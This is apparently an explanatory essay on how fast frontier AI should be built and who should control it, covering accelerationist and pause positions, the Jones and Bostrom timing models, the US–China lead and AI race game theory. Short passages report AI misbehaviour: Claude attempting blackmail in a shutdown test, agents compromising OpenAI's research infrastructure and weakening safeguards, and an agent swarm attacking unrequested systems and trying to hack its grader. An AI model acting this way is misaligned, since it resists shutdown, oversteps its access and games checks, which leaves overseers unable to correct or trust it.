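# Who Should Control Advanced AI Projects? Racing, Slowing Down and the Case for Careful Developers

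## The developers, the two camps and what is in dispute

Frontier developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are only a few because this training takes vast numbers of specialised chips and a research staff that few organisations can assemble. Several of their leaders say publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, while continuing to build it. People disagree about how fast these companies should move, who should run the leading projects, and who should have authority over the people who run them.

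OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX has an AI division, formerly a separate company called xAI, which makes Grok. The leading Chinese laboratories include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the AI teams at Alibaba. They release many of their models for anyone to download and have generally trailed the best American laboratories. A developer's lead is the time its nearest rival would need to match its best model, and some of the positions below only work if leads are long.

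### What training involves and what could go wrong

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, while a procedure gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss, the usual metric for this stage, as a measure of how well the raw model can compress text (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In this stage it learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant.

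People do a lot of work around both stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and then add what worked to a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole loop.

No one writes out a finished model's behaviour line by line, so engineers cannot simply look inside it to see why it acts as it does. Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026) describes such models as "grown, not built". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Developers can train for good behaviour and test for it, but a model that passes the tests may still have learned something other than what they wanted.

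Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the main dangers in an essay of January 2026, which Vox summarises. The first is loss of control, in which a model picks up harmful patterns of reasoning that its makers cannot see and acts on them. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude attempted blackmail after staff told it they were going to shut it down. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way but gives little evidence of how often one would. Small cases have since occurred outside such tests. OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had compromised its research infrastructure. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards against problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

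Misuse doesn't require a misaligned model. Few people today have the skill to engineer a dangerous virus, and Amodei fears that a capable enough assistant would give that skill to anyone who wanted it. AI could also concentrate power. An autocracy could use language models to transcribe and analyse every conversation within reach of a camera, and autonomous weapons would remove the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire on their own people, as they sometimes do. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei also worries about concentrated wealth and power more generally, and that worry covers the developers themselves.

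These dangers do not all call for the same policy. People who mainly fear losing control of AI have a reason to go slowly, while those who mainly fear a dictatorship with the best AI have a reason to get there first. Amodei has both concerns. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarizes his view as being that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Keeping the strongest models in a few hands to guard against misuse also worsens the concentration of power. Much of the disagreement between the camps is about which danger to put first.

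### Where the labels come from

Accelerationists hold that advanced AI should arrive as fast as possible, or at least that nobody should deliberately slow it. Their online movement calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Its best-known advocate, the former Google researcher Guillaume Verdon, posted under a pseudonym until the press identified him in 2023. NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate* quotes the movement's founding post, which expresses the hope that "technocapital" would bring about "the next evolution of consciousness". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the idea a wider audience with his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that failing to develop AI that could have prevented deaths is a form of murder. Prospect reports that his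 list of opposing ideas included the precautionary principle, tech ethics and risk management.

Most accelerationists hold more conventional views than those in the founding post. In Vox's account, they regard the catastrophe scenarios as science fiction and say better AI might save people who are now dying of cancer or Alzheimer's. They also distrust regulation because large companies can afford compliance teams and safety tests while start-ups cannot, so safety rules may protect the incumbents who ask for them.

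The word "decelerationist" mostly comes from opponents, who shorten it to "decel" or say "doomer" instead. It covers anyone who wants advanced AI built more slowly, or halted, so that safety work can catch up. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published this side's landmark open letter. Its signatories, including Musk, asked all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading developer paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about the need for caution but thought the letter was not the best approach. Others already wanted more than six months. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNBC that governments should be ready to halt AI systems indefinitely, until developers can "robustly demonstrate the safety of their systems".

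Later campaigns moved towards that longer demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Signatories wanted the ban to last until the work had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed it could proceed safely. Unlike the six-month pause requested in 2023, this prohibition had no end date and could last indefinitely if those conditions were never met.

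Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a position between the two camps in November 2023. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as better cyber-security or defences against pandemics, ahead of those that help attackers or concentrate control. He agrees with the accelerationists that technology has mostly been good for people but, unlike them, he cares which technologies come first. In early 2025 he also discussed a temporary worldwide cut in available computing power as a last resort, which few accelerationists would accept.

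Comments under KatjaGrace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggest that the camps disagree about more than the size of the risk. Adam Kaufman argued that some people would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of aligned superintelligence, while others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction even with a 90% chance of utopia. Another commenter replied that accelerationists do tend to give low estimates of the risk, and that many who admit a serious risk also make the factual claim that things will go worse if another country builds superintelligence first. Matthew Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, said that his disagreements with others often come down to values, such as how much weight to give to ageing parents who would die during a delay. If he is right, better evidence about the risk would reduce the disagreement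 but not end it.

Some people belong to neither camp. Prospect's columnist thinks both focus too much on the distant future and wants more attention paid to biased systems already in use. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides.

### Why the labels fit companies badly

In March 2026 Vox placed OpenAI, Meta and Google towards the accelerationist end of the industry and Anthropic towards the cautious end. Six months later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. He wrote this three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the company published figures on the same day showing how much faster its own research was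 going. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and launched xAI the same year. Amodei dislikes "doomerism", which he compares to religion, but he also wrote, in an essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". By September he was calling for the industry to slow down.

One explanation is self-interest. Huxiu's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese commentary that treats the debate as theatre, assigns a commercial or political motive to everyone in it. In its account, Anthropic wants a reputation for safety before selling shares to the public, and Musk gains if the leading developers wait for him. Among the opponents of slowing, Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia sells the hardware, while President Trump worries about losing the American lead over China and has midterm elections coming. Kahn argues more mildly that Anthropic's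 safety work has also made its models more reliable, which business customers like. All of this may be true, but because a motive can be found for every position, motives can't be used to judge which position is correct.

The other explanation is that a company can consistently warn about very powerful AI and race to build it if it believes that somebody will build it whether or not the company does. Anthropic argues that such a company should work at the frontier, because only the most advanced systems pose the gravest risks, and a company that tests the fifth-best model will learn little about them. This argument depends on whether the belief is true, and on whether the company's own presence makes it more likely to be true.

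Accelerationist arguments can also support slowing down. Under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defends pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it.

### Three questions and five answers

People often treat three separate questions as one: how fast anyone should build advanced AI, who should build it, and who should govern the builder, with the power to inspect it, overrule it or replace its management. A nationalist and a libertarian might both want maximum speed, the first under government control and the second with no control at all. Someone who trusts Anthropic's present leadership has decided who should build AI but not who should govern the builder, since leaders can leave or change their minds, and shareholders may want something else.

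Most of the public argument is about the first two questions, and the positions in it reduce to roughly five.

| Answer | What its advocates want | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Build as fast as possible | Delay costs more than it saves, or losing to a rival is worse than the added risk |
| Build carefully from the front | A developer that puts safety first holds the lead and spends it on safety | The lead is long enough, the developer really spends it, and its presence does not speed up everyone else |
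| Slow down together | Developers or governments agree to pace capabilities | Each party can check on the others, and outsiders cannot quickly catch up |
| Stop alone | One developer halts capability work without waiting for rivals | The halt lowers the total danger even if rivals carry on |
| Halt worldwide | Governments forbid further advances until developers can show they are safe | States can agree on a ban and enforce it, and the danger justifies the cost |

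The second answer is a form of safety-minded stewardship, the idea that the people who run the leading projects should put safety first and accept limits on their own power and speed. It is compatible with the third answer, and Anthropic holds both. It builds at the frontier and says the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also says the whole field might need to slow as it gets closer to systems that can improve themselves.

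### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, in the extreme case without human involvement. If AI does much of the research, the developer with the best model also has the best research tool, so a small lead might grow into a large one, which would make being second more frightening. Recursive self-improvement also makes alignment failures harder to contain. According to The Decoder, Anthropic worries that rare misalignments could compound from one generation of models to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Kaplan thinks developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

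In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from 1% in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents ran on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screens every action they take, and in one month it blocked over 20,000 out of more than a billion, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, so it is best to treat the figure as an estimate with an unknown error. The rise since March is probably more informative than the level.

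OpenAI instead measures how often its agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. In October 2026, working without human help, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes reports 35%, up from 13%. Success varied a lot by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the agents may not have improved as much as the success rates did. Its September 6 post adds that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced and that people still set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and concedes in the same post that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement.

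Neither company's figure directly shows that AI progress has sped up. The best evidence for that comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic allowed METR to examine its internal data for about 11 weeks, and METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI itself was responsible. It also thought that the gain might not extend to messier work, and that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

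Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

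## What a delay costs and what it buys

### The case for speed

Slowing AI down has drawbacks, and some of the people who want to slow it down acknowledge them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, each year of delay will mean many more deaths like that one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent years warning that AI might cause human extinction, but he now also stresses the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal without it.

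Delay also means less economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers what would happen if AI raised annual growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10%. Living standards would then double in about seven years instead of about 35. Poor people would gain most, because extra income matters most to them, and Jones expects them to be more willing than the rich to take risks for it.

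Better AI might also make people safer, for instance by helping to counter new bioweapons. A pause would prolong the period in which people can misuse existing models while no stronger ones are available for defence. In 2023 City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that no global authority could enforce a pause, so safety depended on whether America or its rivals developed advanced AI first.

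### The case for delay

Researchers could use extra time to find out why models misbehave and to develop training methods that prevent it. Companies could secure their models against theft, and legislatures could write laws. Amodei adds that the public should have a say in how people use the technology, which also takes time.

Amodei thinks the danger is close. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. The damage was small, but he worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked machines. This is an informed guess, and nobody has a good way to estimate its probability.

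The other main argument for delay is that a developer that waits a year unnecessarily can go ahead the year after, but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. Advocates of speed can answer that deaths during the wait are also permanent. Since both mistakes are irreversible, the choice depends on how many people each would kill and how likely each is.

### A break-even calculation

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, and the only other thing at stake is a risk that it kills everyone. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of 0.75% of the people now alive. To save an equal number of them in expectation, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%.

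The threshold moves a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that pays for one year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points (1 in 133) |
| AI would prevent every death, but each person saved gains 10 years, while the average person has 40 to lose | 0.19 points (1 in 533) |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points (1 in 1,333) |
| AI would prevent every death, and 99 future people count for each person now alive | 0.0075 points (1 in 13,333) |

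These thresholds are for how much a delay reduces the risk, though people often argue about how large the risk is. Someone who thinks a year of research would cut the risk from 2% to 1% should wait, even on the strictest row of the table, but there is no reason to wait if you think the risk is 20% and would stay there.

The traditional case for delay rests mostly on the last row. If extinction would prevent a vast number of future lives, almost any reduction in risk is worth a year's delay. But *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extinction by AI differs from extinction by asteroid, because AIs that replaced humanity might carry on a civilisation as valuable as ours. In that case, the argument from future generations depends on a preference for humans over other minds, and only the gains and losses to people alive today remain to be weighed.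 For their sake, the essay favours acceleration if the extinction risk is below about 15%. Commenters replied that nobody knows whether AIs would have moral value, and that a civilisation with alien goals would probably neglect most of what people care about. The essay answers that this uncertainty could favour either side, but uncertainty still seems a poor reason to risk every future human life.

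Giving weight to future people doesn't justify waiting forever, because other things could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that accumulates while nobody launches it. In this model, accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole.

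### Jones on growth against extinction

Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for growth. His answer depends mainly on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, but when γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit.

In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises to g/δ. That value is about 6 in the United States today ($250,000 divided by annual consumption of $40,000). If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should stop when the value reaches 10. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction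 is one in three. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years and the total risk is 4%. If δ is 2% instead, society should not use the AI at all, because g/δ is 5 and the value of a year of life is already above that. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration.

His richer model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble at the start. This table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

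| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer life justifies a larger one because its value isn't capped in the same way. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people would accept a risk of more than one in four to get it. So the economic case for speed depends much more on medicine than on growth.

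Giving more weight to the future has opposite effects on the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. With infinite consumption, no medical gains and γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Many people would reject the 91% figure. One reason, according to Jones, is that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, whereas most people think the chance of extinction is worse.

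Jones's 2023 paper compares using AI with not using it, and leaves out the possibility that waiting would make it safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to cover pauses. After a coding error in the first version was corrected, the results included cases where some pause was optimal. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that, at the usual value placed on a life, an American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He finds that in most scenarios spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified, even for people who care nothing about future generations. Safety spending doesn't have to delay cures, so accelerationists could support it too.

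### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that everyone dies. This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

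The more useful model lets people wait while the AI gets safer. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work shrinks it, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate afterwards. The best time to launch is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. In other words, people should wait until the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), because after that the deaths during further waiting outweigh the gain in safety. With Bostrom's values of m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays.

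| Risk today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When progress on safety is very slow, it is usually better to launch now, since waiting achieves little. Very fast progress favours a short wait, because the work will soon be done. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and progress is slow or moderate.

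Bostrom's assumed death rate of 1 in 40 a year deserves more scrutiny than it has received. It implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom picks it because it gives the right average lifespan, but for a wait of a few years, the actual rate of about 0.75% is the relevant one. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, Bostrom's rate implies launching once the risk is down to 19%, while the actual rate implies waiting until it is about 6%.

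Other changes to the model matter less. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the wait, but can shorten it if life after launch is much better than life now. Risk aversion lengthens the wait somewhat. Giving priority to the old, sick and poor shortens it, because they have less to lose and less time left.

The strongest objections are to what Bostrom leaves out. Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, pointed out that people care about their descendants and humanity's future. One reran the model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, and found the results very sensitive to this change. Another noticed that Bostrom allows x to stand for the share of people who die. His arithmetic would then justify killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Others asked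 why he gives no probability to ordinary biology extending lives, which would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom agreed that it would, but said progress there had been slow. He also said that he doesn't think ethics is only about existing people, and that he was working out what one reasonable view implies.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds that defence too convenient. In *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom says nothing about asking them, but Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This objection is separate from the others because it would apply even if Bostrom's calculations were right.

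### Would anyone use the time?

Bostrom's formula depends most on r, the speed at which extra time makes AI safer, and no one has measured it. Amodei's case for slowing down amounts to a claim that r has gone up. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do these things, so researchers can examine real failures and try to fix them. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

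Bostrom expects the most rapid safety progress just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely, because only then can researchers test the actual system and use it in their work. He predicts a very productive period of weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress and then smaller gains. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards that capability and pausing once it exists, often for months or a few years. In some of his scenarios, speeding up now is worthwhile because it brings the productive period sooner.

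This advice assumes that a system is harmless until its makers choose to launch it. The 2026 incidents count against that assumption, since agents caused trouble inside a developer's own research infrastructure. A developer that uses its newest model to build the next one has in a sense already launched it. The argument that better models are more useful to study also has a problem, because it will be just as true next year. At some point the model worth studying will also be able to do serious damage, and Amodei and Bostrom disagree about how close to that point it is safe to go.

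Amodei's dismissal of a pause in 2023 is also questionable. He may be right about alignment research, but work on laws and institutions didn't depend on having a more capable model to study. According to City Journal's article against pausing, society had settled questions like those AI raised through decades of legislation and litigation, but this time it didn't even have days. A pause might have provided some of that time. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people will be less willing to pause when it would help. A commenter on his paper thought this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but was unlikely to be true of one in 2026.

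Extra time is also wasted if the results of safety work don't affect decisions. Bostrom models a developer that keeps testing its system and launches only when the results look good enough. He assumes the tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even crude tests like these improve the outcome if whoever is in charge is willing to act on a bad result.

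### Does paused progress come back as a jump?

Suppose a government bans large training runs for two years while chip factories keep working and researchers keep improving their algorithms. If the supply of chips doubles every year, four times as many will be available when the ban ends. The first developer to resume could then train a model far beyond any earlier one, without anyone having learned from intermediate models. Bostrom lists this "overhang" among many ways a pause could backfire. Others include work moving to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes, and a temporary pause becoming a permanent ban.

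The overhang argument is sound but limited. The jump would take AI roughly to where it would have been without the pause, so the world would still have had the two years. It would lose the chance to adapt gradually, which matters a great deal if most safety knowledge comes from studying each new generation of models. The jump would be smaller if the pause limited chips as well as training, if the ban were lifted in stages, or if development were slowed rather than halted.

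City Journal used "overhang" differently, to mean the uses of existing models that nobody has found yet. It argued that AI would disrupt society even if all development stopped. If so, a pause would also hold back fewer benefits than the break-even calculation assumes, because doctors and scientists could keep finding uses for the models they have.

### How much slowing the American lead allows

In the United States, the most influential argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. President Trump made it in September 2026, when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei wants to slow down, but he wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. By December he was saying he would support a full pause only as part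 of a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

The estimated American lead over China is short. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. More recently, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* put China's best models "several months or more" behind. These estimates are rough, but they show no sign that the gap has widened much.

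The gap in computing power looks far larger. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, and David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. An analysis cited by Anthropic puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports. But these figures compare only two companies, and some Chinese developers use smuggled American chips or rent computing power in data centres abroad.

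American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, seem to hurt Chinese AI companies. According to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money. He also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results. Amodei wants tighter controls, including a ban on selling China chipmaking equipment and a crackdown on its remote use of foreign data centres.

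If Chinese developers keep advancing at the speed American ones have set until now, an eight-month lead lets the Americans delay by eight months before they are caught. They could stop completely for eight months, or work at half speed for 16 months and do eight months' worth of work. Either delay is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. The Americans could delay longer if Chinese progress were slower. If Chinese developers moved at 80% of the old American speed, the Americans could slow to 80% indefinitely and keep their lead, a delay of one year over five years. This is the logic behind combining export controls with a slowdown. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he saw no conflict between supporting the controls and worrying about a race, since his worry was about a race between equals.

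The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A government would understandably distrust a joint slowdown proposed by someone who also wants to cut off its chips.

Some critics doubt that the lead matters as much as either side assumes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is in, and how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to make these irrelevant, he adds, there is little reason to assume that the American government will still control it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues that American policy rests on unspecified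 advantages. These criticisms weaken the claim that losing a few months of lead would be a disaster. They do less to answer the fear of a large and lasting Chinese lead, which a long unilateral halt could produce.

### Whether it has to be an arms race

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), written before most of this debate, AI risk researcher Katja Grace argues that an arms race is not the only way to model the situation. A weapon is useful to whoever builds it first, but a superintelligence that nobody can control might kill everyone, including its makers, which would make coming first worthless. Grace groups such a system with machines that nobody builds because nobody would want one. On this view, a country that understood the danger would hold back for its own sake, even without a treaty or trust in its rivals.

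Her other evidence is that people often hold back valuable technologies. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, although both might make them more competitive and no agreement between them covers either. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccine ban shows that restraint is possible, but an accelerationist could equally cite it as evidence of the harm restraint does.

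Grace's argument is strongest if the winner of the race would almost certainly lose control of the AI it built. A government that thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control may still race to come first, even though losing control would be a catastrophe for everyone. So her argument depends on what the people in charge believe about the danger. Trump, who blames the growing opposition to AI on "very negative forces", doesn't seem to believe in the danger.

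## How competition lowers safety: race models and laboratory games

Grace expects a country that understood the danger to hold back for its own sake. Game theorists who model AI races tend to be less hopeful. In their models, developers who know that a careless launch could be disastrous still cut safety, because a rival might do the same and launch first. How far this race to the bottom goes depends mostly on how close the rivals are and how much each of them minds losing.

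### A leader and a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

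A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much the team minds a rival succeeding. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone can see that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by D. To overtake, the follower has to cut its safety to just below s − D, where s is the leader's safety. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

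s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the follower. That level is D/e, capped at 1. The results for a gap of 0.2 are below.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Value to the follower of overtaking | Value to the follower of letting the leader win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
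| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | none | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The leader cuts safety because the follower could overtake it, even though the follower never does. A race can therefore be very dangerous even if the same team leads from start to finish. The enmity in this derivation is the follower's, so the leader's own lack of enmity does not let it take more precautions if the follower still dreads losing.

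D is a difference in skill, measured on the same scale as safety. The model doesn't convert months of lead into units of D, so it can't be used to estimate how much safety an eight-month lead over China would allow.

### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. When μ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal and take no precautions.

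Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams lower safety most clearly in the top row, where each team's safety is μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, and n is the number of teams. With one rival, a team would win half the time anyway, and cutting safety would spoil some of those wins. With four rivals, it would win only a fifth of the time, so it has fewer wins to spoil. Extra teams instead reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take big risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ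 at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Surprisingly, teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, are never less safe than teams that know only their own or everyone's. A follower that can see it is close behind has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that can see the follower has to respond. Teams that know nothing face neither pressure. When skill matters little and enmity is low, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own.

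Some developers now publish estimates of how much AI speeds up their research. In the model, such figures can make every team less careful. But the model only covers information about capability. Teams cannot show one another what precautions they take, or promise precautions in return for the same from others. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of publishing progress, but it has little bearing on publishing safety tests. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build.

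They suggest reducing enmity between teams through shared technology, joint projects and common aims, and reducing the number of teams through mergers.

### When racing spreads although everyone would prefer safety

The teams in that model choose once. Real developers make many choices and can react to what their rivals did last time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the race as a repeated game. Two developers must complete W rounds of work to reach a large prize, B. In each round, a developer works either safely, at a cost c, or unsafely, at no extra cost and s times as fast. The two also share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed.

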